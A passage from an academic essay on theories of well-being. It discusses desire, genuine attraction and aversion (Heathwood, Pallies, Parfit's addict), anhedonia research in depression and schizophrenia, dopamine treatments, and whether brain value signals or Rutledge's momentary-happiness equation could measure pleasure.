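Desire-satisfaction theorists could instead exclude desires that come from a malfunction. Holton and Berridge call drug craving as clear a case of irrational desire as anyone is likely to find, because a system that normally makes people want beneficial things has gone wrong. But they don't think the same is true of ordinary gambling addictions, which begin with something the person enjoyed or benefited from. Suppose one man gambles compulsively because of his Parkinson's medication, and another has an equally strong compulsion that began with an enjoyable evening at the races.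 On this proposal, placing a bet would presumably benefit only the second man, which is hard to believe if neither now enjoys it.

### Accepting the conclusion

A desire theorist could instead accept that Parfit's drug is good for you. In his 2005 paper, Heathwood responds this way to a milder case, in which late-night advertising makes him want a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. He thinks he is better off with it if he is glad when it arrives and stays satisfied with it, however he came to want it.

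He does require that a person still has the desire when they get what they want. That explains why many such purchases do people no good, since the desire has often gone by the time the parcel arrives. The requirement might also help with Parfit's case if the urge disappears as soon as the needle goes in, but Parfit could stipulate that the urge lasts until the injection is over.

If the drug is good for you, it would also be good for your children. Anyone who could guarantee them a lifelong supply would then have some reason to get them addicted, which few people could believe.

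The man with the vacuum cleaner is a more persuasive case because he is *glad* to have what he wanted. Parfit's description suggests only that you would be driven to take your injection, not that you would be glad of it. In his later paper, Heathwood counts only desires for things that genuinely appeal to the person.

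## Which desires count towards well-being

Heathwood counts only some desires because he thinks the word "want" covers two different states, and only one of them matters to well-being.

He illustrates the difference with a story by Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling longs for a walk in the country, but a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. Gosling visits the man instead, without enthusiasm. Afterwards he says he didn't want to go at all. A friend could reply that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted to visit the man more than he wanted to walk. Both remarks sound true, which suggests that "want" has a different sense in each.

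In the *behavioural* sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to bring about, and what they want most is what they would choose. In the sense of *genuine attraction*, people want what they find appealing, are at least a little enthusiastic about and tend to think of with pleasure. Gosling wanted to make the visit in the behavioural sense, but he was genuinely attracted only to the walk. Heathwood holds that satisfying a merely behavioural desire does a person no good in itself. Many economists have preferred the behavioural sense, partly because they can observe what people choose, but Heathwood points out that making well-being easy to measure doesn't make a theory of it more likely to be true.

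### Radios, pizza and cigarettes

Quinn's Radio Man turns on every radio he sees. If satisfying any desire is good for a person, he would benefit greatly from turning on a shop full of radios. Heathwood's theory implies that he would gain nothing, because having the radios on does not appeal to him. Heathwood suspects that Parfit's addict is in the same position.

In his next case, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, and you say you are full so that your friend will take it. You crave the slice all evening but never regret your choice. This looks like a small sacrifice, but the simplest desire theory implies that you sacrificed nothing, because you got what you most wanted in the behavioural sense. Heathwood can count it as a sacrifice because only eating the slice appealed to you, and you missed out on it.

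In real life you might also be pleased for your friend, or feel guilty if you had taken the slice yourself. Heathwood accepts that if those feelings were strong enough, giving it away would be better for you. This is an advantage over theories that exclude all desires about other people, since parents surely benefit when a child they are excited for does well. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett suggests asking instead for whose sake a person has a desire. You wanted your friend to have the slice for your friend's sake, so getting your wish need not have been good for you. This test handles the pizza case well, but it helps less with a smoker who is quitting, because he wants to quit for his own sake.

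The smoker's month of resisting cravings was miserable, even though he was getting what he most wanted in the behavioural sense. Heathwood explains this by saying that cigarettes appealed to him all month and not smoking never did. The month can still be worth it, because avoiding cancer will let him satisfy many later desires.

These verdicts depend on treating the smoker's craving differently from that of Parfit's addict. Heathwood describes the smoker as genuinely attracted to cigarettes, but thinks the addict probably isn't attracted to the drug. An over-reactive dopamine system might cause either craving, so it would help to know which brain state, if any, is genuine attraction.

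### Four candidates

Suppose Ines has smoked for twenty years. At a bus stop someone lights a cigarette, and she can hardly look at anything else. She expects that smoking one would give her very little pleasure, and she wants to quit. She asks for a cigarette anyway and smokes it. Whether it does her any good depends on what genuine attraction is:

| If genuine attraction is | What appeals to Ines | Is smoking good for her? |
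|---|---|---|
| Incentive salience | The cigarette, strongly | Yes, very |
| A considered goal | Quitting | No, it frustrates her desire |
| Expected enjoyment | The cigarette, slightly | Yes, slightly |
| Present "liking" | The smoke, as far as she "likes" it while smoking | Only to that extent |

Incentive salience is hard to classify among the desires that might count towards well-being. It seems an obvious candidate because it makes things attractive, but Berridge and Aldridge (2008) classify it as a form of decision utility, the value that a choice reveals, which puts it closer to behavioural desire. It doesn't fit neatly there either, because behavioural desire follows a person's beliefs about how to get things, whereas a cue can trigger "wanting" for something the person believes is worthless.

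Considered goals are a poor candidate for genuine attractions. If they qualified, the smoker's month would have been good, since he achieved his goal every day. Carruthers also argues that desires involving feeling are quite distinct from goals, and that philosophers often confuse the two.

Expected enjoyment is more promising, but expecting to enjoy something is neither necessary nor sufficient for being attracted to it. A woman planting an oak might love the idea of children climbing it after her death. She expects no enjoyment from their climbing, but the thought of it pleases her now. And someone can correctly predict that they would enjoy a party but feel no enthusiasm for going.

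"Liking" is a reaction to something present, such as a taste in the mouth, whereas most of what appeals to people is absent. The salt-starved rats licked at a lever before any salt came, so "liking" may extend to things an animal only expects. But "liking" need not be conscious, and Heathwood thinks that finding something appealing is consciously felt.

The best fit is probably the pleasure a person feels now in the thought of something, though this isn't exactly any of the four. It may well depend on the same circuits as "liking". The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Heathwood cites, suggests that a desire combines a feeling of being drawn to something with striving to get it. That would fit the brain findings, because sensitization could increase the striving without increasing the feeling. To know whether Ines is genuinely attracted to the cigarette, we would have to ask whether the thought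 of smoking it pleases her, but researchers who study craving more often ask people how much they want a drug.

### Can a craving be a genuine attraction?

A craving can make a cigarette seem irresistible to someone who won't enjoy it, which is a difficulty for Heathwood. If finding the cigarette irresistible in this way counts as finding it appealing, his theory implies that smoking is very good for Ines.

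Heathwood accepts part of this. He thinks that if the drug did appeal to Parfit's addict and had no bad effects, supplying it would be like introducing someone to a new food or hobby that they come to love. The comparison is persuasive, but people who love a new food enjoy eating it. Heathwood's imagined addict is attracted to the feelings the drug produces and stays attracted while having them, which on Heathwood's own theory of pleasure means that the addict enjoys them.

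A harder case would be someone who is attracted to taking a drug but gets no pleasure from it. Heathwood comes close to this in a footnote about a recovering heroin addict who finds the ritual itself appealing, including tying the tourniquet and feeling the liquid go in. The addict relapses, but this time the drug has no effect. Heathwood says the ritual did the addict a little good, though probably less than the harm of missing the high and being dismayed at having given in. This sounds right, but perhaps only because we imagine the addict enjoying the ritual.

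Heathwood holds that anyone who is attracted to something, and believes that it is happening, thereby takes pleasure in it. So if the addict did not enjoy even the ritual, Heathwood would have to say that it did not genuinely appeal to them, at least by the time they performed it. This excludes the troublesome cravings, which bring no pleasure even when the person knowingly satisfies them, but it also lets a hedonist say that pleasure is what matters.

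In *Happiness and Desire Satisfaction* (2022), Heathwood treats attraction as basic and defines pleasure in terms of it. On this view, pleasure helps us recognise attraction, as a rash helps a doctor recognise measles, but attraction does not consist in pleasure. This answers the charge that his definitions are circular, but it does not show that attraction is what makes things good for people. If attraction and pleasure always occur together when a desire is knowingly satisfied, we cannot use those cases to determine which of them matters.

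Smithies tries to show that attraction can occur without pleasure. Barbara is watching a game in a bar and asks the bartender not to change the channel. She is depressed without realising it, and she feels no pleasure in watching. If she is attracted to watching, then being attracted to something and believing that it is happening is not enough for pleasure. If Heathwood's only reason for denying that she is attracted is that she feels no pleasure, his definition of pleasure becomes trivial. He has a reasonable answer to this particular case, though. Barbara wants to keep watching because she hopes to start enjoying the game, so she may be attracted to the enjoyment, which hasn't happened yet, rather than to watching.

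A stronger reply to the hedonist is that people can be attracted to things outside their own experience. Suppose two mothers are equally happy because they believe their sons are safe at sea, but one son has drowned without his mother knowing. A hedonist has to say that the two women are equally well off until the news arrives. A desire theorist who counts only genuine attractions can say that only one of them has what she wants. On this view, pleasure helps identify which desires matter, but the son's safety is good for his mother in its own right.

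*Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* (2023), by James Fanciullo, argues that desire theorists and objective list theorists, as well as hedonists, should require a good thing to engage a person's feelings.

### Attraction and aversion

The smoker's month may have been bad because he missed something appealing, or because he hated being without it. Most desire theories don't distinguish these two explanations, but Pallies (2022) argues in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* that they should.

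Pallies wants very much not to be covered in ants. Being covered in them would be awful, but an ordinary ant-free walk to work is hardly a triumph. He also dreams of being interviewed on television. An interview would be wonderful, but an ordinary day without one is no great loss. Compared with not having the desire at all, the effects on his well-being might be:

| Desire | If he gets what he wants | If he doesn't |
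|---|---|---|
| Not to be covered in ants | +1 | −5 |
| To be on television | +5 | −1 |

Many desire theorists think that satisfying a desire is good, and frustrating it bad, in proportion to its strength. On this view, satisfying a desire of strength *s* adds *a* × *s* to well-being and frustrating it subtracts *b* × *s*, where *a* and *b* are the same for every desire. The loss is then always *b*/*a* times the gain. But the loss is five times the gain in the ants example and a fifth of the gain in the television example, so no choice of *a* and *b* fits both. The same problem arises with any numbers that make the ratio of loss to gain differ between the two examples.

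Pallies therefore replaces desire with two attitudes, attraction and aversion. On his view, getting what we are attracted to is good for us and getting what we are averse to is bad for us, but missing the first is not bad and escaping the second is not good. He is strongly averse to ants and only weakly attracted to being free of them, which explains the first row of the table.

Heathwood offers a different explanation of a similar case, which comes from Fred Feldman. Lois looks at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum, thinks how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and wants not to be. She gains nothing when this desire is satisfied, and Heathwood says this is because the possibility is too remote to stir her feelings. But Pallies imagines waking from a nightmare, mistaking the tickle of the sheets for ants and feeling real horror. He vividly wants not to be covered in ants, and he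 isn't, yet the satisfaction of this desire still seems to do him no good. Heathwood could say that he benefits once he realises the truth and feels relieved, but that benefit seems to be the relief itself.

The division also gives a natural account of many cravings. Suppose Ines is not attracted to smoking but has an aversion of strength 10 to being without a cigarette. If satisfying any desire adds its strength to her well-being, smoking scores +10. On Pallies's view, going without scores −10 and smoking brings her back to 0. Smoking is better for her than going without, but it leaves her no better off than someone who never wanted a cigarette. This account doesn't fit every craving, because incentive salience can pull people towards a thing without making its absence unpleasant.

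Shelly Kagan objected to an earlier version of this idea because a person could be both attracted and averse to the same feature of something, which would then be both good and bad for them. This doesn't trouble Pallies, who thinks a long car ride with an old school friend could be both good and bad for him if he had mixed feelings about it. Wayne Sumner objected that wanting it not to rain and being averse to rain are the same attitude under two descriptions. Pallies replies that dreading rain plainly differs from being delighted by the prospect of sunshine.

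Fanciullo raises a more serious problem in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*. Attraction can lead to disappointment as well as delight, and aversion to relief as well as dread. A day of feeling only disappointment seems worse than a day of staring at a wall and feeling nothing. But if the only thing that is bad for us is getting what we are averse to, disappointment can be bad only when we are averse to the disappointment itself.

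Fanciullo argues that this leads to a regress. People feel anxiety or dread when they know they are getting something they are averse to, so disappointment would have to come with anxiety whenever it was bad for them. This anxiety is also bad, so they would need an aversion to it, which would produce more anxiety, and so on. Yet someone who learns that the pizza isn't coming usually just feels disappointed.

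The argument's weak point is its claim that each aversion must produce a further feeling. People dislike headaches they already have without also dreading them, and perhaps disliking a feeling is part of its being unpleasant. Fanciullo allows a similar reply, that feeling disappointed just *is* seeing one's desire as frustrated. The regress also threatens only theories that say nothing else is good or bad, and he notes that Pallies claims less than that. The simplest solution is to say that pleasant and unpleasant feelings matter in themselves.

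### Hedonic subjectivism

Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, accepts that pleasure is good in itself and also uses it to explain why other things are good:

A person's attitude makes something good for them if and only if they are disposed to take pleasure in it.

Displeasure makes things bad in the same way. To take pleasure in something is to have a pleasant experience that represents it. A person can therefore take pleasure in an imaginary flying car, but they benefit from the car only if they really have one.

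This view differs from hedonism because it holds that the car itself would be good for them. Pallies illustrates the difference with three violinists who play at a party. Newbie would love to have the guests' attention. Diva takes attention for granted and hates being ignored. Paycheck cares only about the money. All three get so absorbed in playing that they never find out whether anyone listened. According to Pallies, Newbie is much better off if the guests listened, Diva is much worse off if they didn't, and it makes little difference to Paycheck. A hedonist sees no difference for any of them, because they feel the same either way. Anyone who thinks a real life is better than one in the experience machine has a reason to side with Pallies, though hedonists may well prefer their own verdict.

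The view also applies to cravings. In Pallies's version of Parfit's example, the addict can satisfy each urge immediately by pressing a button on the wrist, but takes no pleasure in the drug or even in the thought of it. Pallies concludes that this person is no better off than someone with neither the urges nor the drug, so "wanting" alone does not make anything good for anyone. Smithies similarly compares rats with raised dopamine to Radio Man, arguing that the rats' urge to eat gives them no reason to eat.

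Real cravings may include some pleasure in the thought of their object. Suppose Ines loves the thought of the first cigarette of the day, although it always disappoints her. On Pallies's view as it stands, that cigarette is good for her in one respect, however flat it tastes. Pallies could avoid this result by requiring the disposition to last until she gets the cigarette, just as Heathwood requires the desire to last. Newbie would still benefit from an audience she never noticed, because she remains disposed to take pleasure in it as she plays.

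David Chalmers raises a different objection. He imagines "Vulcans", conscious beings that feel no pleasure or displeasure but still have serious goals, such as advancing science or helping others. Hedonic subjectivism implies that their attitudes don't make anything good for them. Heathwood reaches a similar conclusion about a being that tries to win at chess but would not mind losing. He warns against picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, because Spock cares about things and even cries.

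Pallies challenges Chalmers to say what in a Vulcan's experience could make success matter to it. He argues that valuing its goals is not enough, and gives the example of Eva, who believes that walking to work through the park is good for her because her parents always told her so. She has never enjoyed it, and if the belief slowly faded, she would seem to lose nothing. But a walk to work is a small thing, and it is harder to believe that a Vulcan gains nothing when a vaccine it has worked on for forty years succeeds. Pallies allows that achievement could be good for the Vulcan whatever its attitude, but then the vaccine's success would be no better for this Vulcan than for one that had achieved the same thing without valuing it.

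## Loss of motivation and loss of enjoyment in mental illness

Depression and schizophrenia can take away much of a person's enjoyment, motivation, or both, though no human being is quite like Chalmers's Vulcans, who pursue goals without ever enjoying anything. Clinicians use the word anhedonia for a loss of enjoyment, motivation, or both, but it originally meant a reduced experience of pleasure. The DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, now defines the symptom as "markedly diminished interest or pleasure" in nearly all activities, so a marked loss of either is enough to meet the definition.

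Treadway and Zald (2011), in *Reconsidering anhedonia in depression*, argue that researchers must separate loss of motivation from loss of enjoyment to find the causes of each in the brain. People with motivational anhedonia have little drive to do things they used to enjoy, while people with consummatory anhedonia get little pleasure from those things when they do them. Both are still called anhedonia, probably partly because they are hard to tell apart in conversation. A patient who says she no longer enjoys seeing friends may not have seen any for months, so she may be describing a loss of motivation.

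### Measuring motivation and enjoyment

To measure motivation, Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009), in *Worth the 'EEfRT'?*, adapted Salamone's experiments on how hard rats will work for food. In each trial, the player has five seconds to choose between two tasks. The easy task is to press a button 30 times in 7 seconds with the index finger, for $1. The hard task is to press it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the weaker hand, for up to $4.30. The screen also shows the chance that a completed task will pay, which is 12, 50 or 88 percent. If the hard task offers $4 at a 50 percent chance, it is worth $2 on average and the easy task 50 cents. But a hard trial takes about twice as long, and the game ends after 20 minutes, so choosing hard tasks leaves time for fewer trials.

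The 61 players were students, not patients. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about anhedonia chose the hard task less often. Ten extra points were associated with 14 percent lower odds of choosing it, and with 42 percent lower odds when it offered a 50 percent chance of winning more than $3.50. This doesn't show why they avoided the hard task, since someone might choose the easy one because pressing is tiring, because they expect to lose, or because they wouldn't enjoy spending the money. *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* found no lack of effort in people with high anhedonia but no diagnosis, though it cites an experiment in which depressed patients gripped a handle less hard for money than healthy people did.

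Enjoyment is easier to test directly. Researchers can give people something sweet and ask how pleasant it is, as they did with the Parkinson's patients whose ratings were normal. In animal studies of depression, they more often measure how much sugar water a stressed rat drinks, which depends on both how much the rat likes it and how much the rat wants it.

Many clinical studies rely on a questionnaire, the Snaith–Hamilton Pleasure Scale, which covers pleasures such as a favourite food or drink. People fill it in without the food or drink in front of them, so they have to remember or imagine the pleasure, yet researchers often treat the score as a measure of present enjoyment.

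Other questionnaires ask about anticipation separately, but that word is ambiguous too. Someone can predict that she will enjoy a holiday, or feel pleasure now at the thought of it. Psychologists call the prediction *anticipated* pleasure and the feeling *anticipatory* pleasure. According to *The cognitive model of negative symptoms*, a review of research on schizophrenia, most studies meant to measure the prediction used a scale that seems to measure the feeling. If Smithies is right that desire is a disposition to take pleasure in a prospect, that scale comes close to measuring desire.

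### Findings in depression

In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people with depression and 51 without to rate how much they wanted and liked various snacks, first from pictures, then with the snacks in front of them, and then as they tasted them.

When shown pictures of the snacks, the patients wanted them about 5 points less than the healthy group did, on a 100-point scale. This gap closed when real snacks replaced the pictures, mostly because the healthy group's ratings fell by about 6 points, while the patients' rose by about 1. The patients liked the snacks as much as the healthy group did, before and after tasting them. The data were about nine times as likely if the patients' liking did not drop, relative to the healthy group's, between the pictures and the real food as if it did.

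The evidence that the patients wanted the snacks less is weaker. The difference was barely statistically significant and came mainly from patients with melancholic depression, a subtype that involves severe anhedonia. Across all participants, however, worse scores on the Snaith–Hamilton scale were associated with lower wanting at the picture stage but not with lower liking afterwards. The scale therefore seems to reflect how people feel about absent rewards more than how much they enjoy present ones.

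Schulz and colleagues caution that other rewards might give different results, and enjoying a biscuit is not much like enjoying a friend's company. Very severely depressed people are also unlikely to volunteer for a tasting. *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* (Tully, 2017) cites studies of major depression in which patients had lost both motivation and enjoyment. It also quotes the writer Andrew Solomon, who had dreamed all his life of publishing a novel but was depressed when his came out to good reviews: "all I felt was nullity".

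Depressed people clearly expect less pleasure from future events. *Transdiagnostic Comparison of Anticipated Hedonic Deficits* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies of people with depression or high depression scores. They expected less pleasure than the comparison groups by 0.62 standard deviations, so the average person in the depressed groups expected less than about 73 percent of the comparison participants did. They also expected more displeasure, by 0.82 standard deviations, but that estimate is very imprecise.

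### Findings in schizophrenia

In the studies that Gao and colleagues combined, people with schizophrenia, or with similar but milder traits, also predicted less pleasure than other people did, but by only 0.22 standard deviations. They did not predict more displeasure.

Evidence conflicts on how much patients enjoy things in the moment. *Rationale and Challenges for a New Instrument for Remote Measurement* describes a study in which pagers prompted 15 patients and 12 healthy people seven times a day for a week to record what they were doing and looking forward to. The patients expected less pleasure from activities with a goal, but they enjoyed what they were doing as much as the healthy people did. A later study by the same research group, with 47 patients and 41 healthy people, did not find this difference in expected pleasure.

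*Increased cortical structural covariance correlates with anhedonia in schizophrenia*, by contrast, found that patients reported less pleasure both in anticipation and in the moment. A recent meta-analysis found the same. The paper suggests that medication may explain some of the disagreement, since most studies include patients on antipsychotics, which act mainly on dopamine. If dopamine does not produce enjoyment, these drugs should mostly reduce the pursuit of rewards. But risperidone, an antipsychotic, reduced the pleasure of music in Ferreri's experiment.

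The results for effort seem more consistent. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* cites several studies in which people with schizophrenia were less willing than others to work harder for larger rewards.

### Treating anhedonia with dopamine drugs

If dopamine drives pursuit but not enjoyment, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors should help people who have lost motivation more than people who have lost enjoyment. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, Ventorp, Asp and colleagues (2026) gave 85 patients with marked anhedonia either pramipexole, a Parkinson's drug, or a placebo for nine weeks, on top of their usual medication. Scores on the Snaith–Hamilton Pleasure Scale, which runs from 14 to 56, improved by 6.5 points with the drug and 2.4 with the placebo. Apathy also improved, but overall depression at nine weeks did not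 differ clearly between the groups.

Ventorp and colleagues suggest that pramipexole may improve enjoyment as well as motivation. The trial can't establish this, because patients answered questions about pleasures that were not present. Having patients taste snacks before and after treatment would be a better test. Expectations may also have affected the answers, since two-thirds of the placebo group guessed correctly that they were on the placebo, mostly because they had not improved. In the third week, 26 percent of patients on the drug reported trouble controlling their buying, compared with 5 percent on the placebo. The difference had gone by week six, but these problems resemble the compulsions of treated Parkinson's patients.

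Earlier trials of other drugs that raise dopamine activity found a smaller benefit. *Pro-dopaminergic pharmacological interventions for anhedonia in depression*, a 2025 review, combined six trials with 2,076 participants and found that the drugs improved anhedonia by an average of 0.24 standard deviations more than placebo, compared with 0.62 in the pramipexole trial.

A different treatment, behavioural activation, has patients plan and do enjoyable things. Schulz and colleagues think it may suit people who have trouble anticipating rewards but still enjoy them. It seems less promising for someone who is already active but doesn't enjoy anything they do.

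### Two patients

Suppose Owen enjoys whatever people put in front of him but pursues nothing. If his sister brings soup and puts on a record, he has a lovely evening, and if she stays away, he sits in silence. Petra works hard, sees her friends and finishes what she starts, but enjoys none of it. These are purer cases than a clinic would usually see, and the theories disagree about them:

| Theory | Owen | Petra |
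|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Benefits whenever he enjoys something | Gets no benefit from success in itself |
| Desire theory, with desire as readiness to act | Gets almost no benefit from anything | Benefits whenever she succeeds |
| Desire theory, counting only genuine attractions | Benefits from what appeals to him while he has it | Gets no benefit if success doesn't appeal to her |
| Pluralism, with pleasure and achievement both good | Benefits from pleasure but achieves nothing | Benefits from achievement but has no pleasure |

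Owen's case is a serious problem for desire theorists who define desire by action, because they have to say that an evening he plainly loves does him no good. Heathwood can say that Owen favours the taste of the soup while it is in his mouth. Heathwood's theory therefore agrees with hedonism here, as it usually does when people know they have what they want.

Hedonists can explain why Owen's condition is bad for him, since he misses every pleasure that someone else doesn't bring him. But if his sister moved in and regularly brought him soup and played him records, hedonists would have to say that he was missing very little. Pluralists, who think there are several basic goods, can say that he would still lack achievement and perhaps full participation in his friendships.

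Petra's case depends on whether achievement is good for someone who gets no pleasure from it. A pluralist can say that it is, unless they accept Fanciullo's requirement that a good thing must engage a person's feelings. A desire theorist could also say that the friends she sees still matter to her, even though she feels nothing when she is with them.

Petra may not stay motivated, because a loss of enjoyment can lead to a loss of motivation, as Tully describes. When an activity gives less pleasure than it used to, the person expects less from it next time and makes less effort to do it. After enough repetitions, the goal seems pointless and the person stops wanting it. A sense of duty might keep Petra going for years, but if this happened to all her goals, she would want nothing at all.

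### The problem of absent desires

Tully thinks this has happened to real people. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl described prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who lay on their bunks, stopped eating and washing, and no longer reacted to threats or punishments. Tully argues that desire theories cannot explain how badly off they were:

1. Only the frustration of a desire is bad in itself for a person.
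2. These prisoners had no desires left to frustrate.
3. So nothing was bad in itself for them.

He finds the conclusion absurd and rejects the first premise. He adds that, on a desire theory, freeing the prisoners would not have benefited them and beating them would not have harmed them. That claim is too strong, because a freed prisoner might recover and satisfy many later desires, and an injury might frustrate some of those desires. But these later effects do not explain why the prisoner's state was already terrible.

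The problem arises even when a person still has some desires. Spaid (2020) argues that desire theories fail to explain why depression is bad for people who want almost nothing. Suppose a depressed man's only desire, of strength 2, is to stay in bed, and he stays there. A busy woman has desires with a total strength of 60 satisfied and others totalling 40 frustrated. If well-being is satisfaction minus frustration, he scores +2 and she scores +20, so his well-being is slightly positive. If it is the proportion of desire satisfied, he is better off than she is, with 100 percent to her 60.

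Some philosophers doubt that depression removes desires. In *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a philosopher who has been unable to get out of bed because of depression calls the idea that severely depressed people want nothing "flummoxing". Someone who cannot get up may badly want to see their children, and a desire theory easily explains why being stuck in bed is then bad for them. It is less clear that Frankl's prisoners still had such desires.

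Perhaps the prisoners still had their desires, but depression masked them, stopping them from affecting how the prisoners felt or acted. When people recover, most of their old desires return, which would be surprising if they had to form them all again. Tully replies that satisfying a masked desire doesn't seem to benefit anyone. If depression has stopped a man wanting or enjoying lasagne, his favourite food, a plate of it does him no more good than any other pasta. This is convincing about lasagne but less so about a depressed father whose daughter survives a dangerous operation. Tully adds that brain damage could destroy a desire completely, and that a person who lost all their desires this way would still be badly off.

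Other replies appeal to different desires. A depressed person may want to want things again, but Tully points out that animals can be depressed and probably have no such wishes. Asking what the prisoners would want if they were fully informed doesn't help either, because information alone does not create desires in someone who cares about nothing. Their past desires are more promising. Tully objects that he is no worse off for failing to satisfy a childhood wish to be an astronaut. But people outgrow such wishes, whereas an illness can take away desires that someone would have kept. A desire theorist would have to explain why that difference matters without assuming that the lost desires were good to have.

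Aversions may provide a better answer for most depressed people. If Pallies is right, getting what we are averse to is bad for us, and depression can remove attractions but leave aversions. Gao and colleagues' finding that depressed people expect more displeasure fits this. A person in misery presumably wants it to stop, and Yu (2025) similarly argues in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire* that the problem arises only when depression leaves someone with no feelings at all.

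That leaves people who neither want nor feel anything. A desire theorist could accept that their condition is neutral and say that depression is bad for them because it deprives them of a better life. Tully cannot believe that the condition of Frankl's prisoners was neutral. Hedonists face the same difficulty, because on their theory someone who feels neither pleasure nor displeasure is also in a neutral condition. Tully suggests that an objective list theory might do better, since the prisoners lacked most of the good things in life and had many of the bad ones. But lacking good things is not obviously bad in itself, so a list theorist would still have to say which bad things a person can suffer without feeling or minding them.

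## Can the brain's value signals measure happiness?

Most of what researchers know about enjoyment in depression comes from asking patients to rate it. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a more direct method, a perfect instrument called a "hedonimeter" that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment and plot it as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line would be the person's total happiness over that time, and adding up everyone's areas would give a population's total happiness.

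Brain scanners can detect signals that rise with the value of what a person is offered or receives. Nobody has built a hedonimeter, and whether these signals could serve as one depends partly on what "value" means.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two things that economists have called utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is when the person lives through it. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful electric shock. He forgets each shock by the next morning, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. The two toasters therefore have the same decision utility but different experienced utility.

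Economists had mostly ignored experienced utility, partly because they thought rational people who want pleasant experiences would choose them, so choices already revealed it. But ordinary memory can mislead people too. When patients in Toronto rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, their later ratings of the whole procedure closely followed the average of their pain at the worst moment and in the last moments (a correlation of 0.67). The procedure's length made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.03).

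Adding a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure can therefore make people remember it as less bad. If a patient's pain is 7 for each of ten minutes, the total is 70 and the average of the peak and the end is 7. An eleventh minute at 3 raises the total to 73 but lowers that average to 5, so the patient should remember the longer procedure as less bad. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them, and those patients remembered the procedure more favourably. Kahneman and colleagues report that people generally choose to repeat whichever episode they remember as better, even if it contained more pain.

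Here choices differ from experience because of memory. In addiction they can also differ because of "wanting", so a signal that predicts choices could mismeasure pleasure for at least two unrelated reasons.

### Two meanings of "common currency"

Neuroscientists often say that the brain has a "common currency", but they mean different things by it. Some mean that the brain puts a person's options on a single scale to choose between them. Others, including Berridge and Kringelbach, mean that different pleasures depend on much the same circuits.

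The idea of a single scale for choice comes from economics. Someone choosing between a film and a game of tennis has no obvious quantity to compare, so it would be convenient if the brain valued both on the same scale. *The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012) combined 13 imaging studies and found that value-related activity clustered in a small area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, in the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex.

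They recognise that this clustering is not enough to show that the area holds a common scale. If it does, its activity should be equal whenever a person finds two different rewards equally desirable. Two studies had tested this, one comparing money with time spent looking at attractive faces and the other comparing money with food. Both found activity that matched the rates at which people traded one reward for the other. Both also involved money, so it was still unclear whether the same would hold for a choice between rewards such as food and company.

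Even if the brain's value signals for two rewards matched perfectly, this would show only that people *preferred* them equally. Someone might be indifferent between a dental check-up and a cinema ticket but enjoy only the film. A Parkinson's patient with a compulsion to gamble might show a stronger signal for a bet than for dinner but enjoy the dinner more. Evidence that different pleasures share brain circuits also doesn't support the idea that people compare options on a single scale when they choose. Baths and songs could please people through the same hotspots even if people chose between them out of habit.

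The two ideas would coincide if people choose by comparing how pleasant each prospect seems, as Carruthers thinks. But the signal would then reflect pleasure in the prospect, and people can be disappointed by what they get. In *Value, pleasure and choice in the ventral prefrontal cortex*, Grabenhorst and Rolls hold that this part of the brain computes expected value, the value of the reward received and experienced pleasure on a common scale. If they are right, a scanner might be able to detect pleasure there, but researchers would still have to distinguish the three quantities, which can differ even though they share a scale.

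### Expecting juice and getting it

Sambuco and Versace (2026), in *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, tried to separate expecting a reward from receiving it. They scanned 23 people who were looking at photographs of appetising food in red or yellow frames. One colour meant participants could press a button to receive a squirt of orange juice, about an eighth of a teaspoon. The other meant no juice would follow.

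The main comparisons used the 19 people who accepted the juice on some trials and declined it on others. When the photograph appeared, the nucleus accumbens was more active on trials where they went on to accept, but it showed no such difference when the juice arrived. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex showed a clear difference when the photograph appeared and its largest difference when the juice arrived.

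This looks like "wanting" followed by "liking", but Sambuco and Versace did not ask anyone how pleasant the juice was, and they accept that their interpretation is an inference. Getting juice differs from getting nothing in ways besides pleasure, such as having something to taste and swallow. A better test would compare squirts of the same juice that people enjoyed to different degrees.

Participants rated the photographs after the scan, and their ratings give us reason to doubt that accumbens activity measures pleasure. On a nine-point scale, photographs that promised juice averaged 6.57 and the others 6.52, but only those that promised juice produced a strong response in the accumbens. Accumbens activity was therefore a poor measure of how pleasant the pictures were, although the ratings might have missed a brief pleasure in expecting the juice.

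### An equation for momentary happiness

A different approach is to ask people repeatedly how happy they are and look for a formula that predicts their answers. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The equation that best predicted their ratings can be written as

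happiness after trial *t* = *w*₀ + Σ γ^(*t* − *j*) × (*w*₁ × CR + *w*₂ × EV + *w*₃ × RPE)

where Σ adds up every trial *j* from the first to the latest. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if the person chose that instead, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the gamble's result minus its expected value. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ show how much each of these matters to a particular person, and *w*₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so winning £1 five trials ago had only about 8 percent of the effect of winning it just now.

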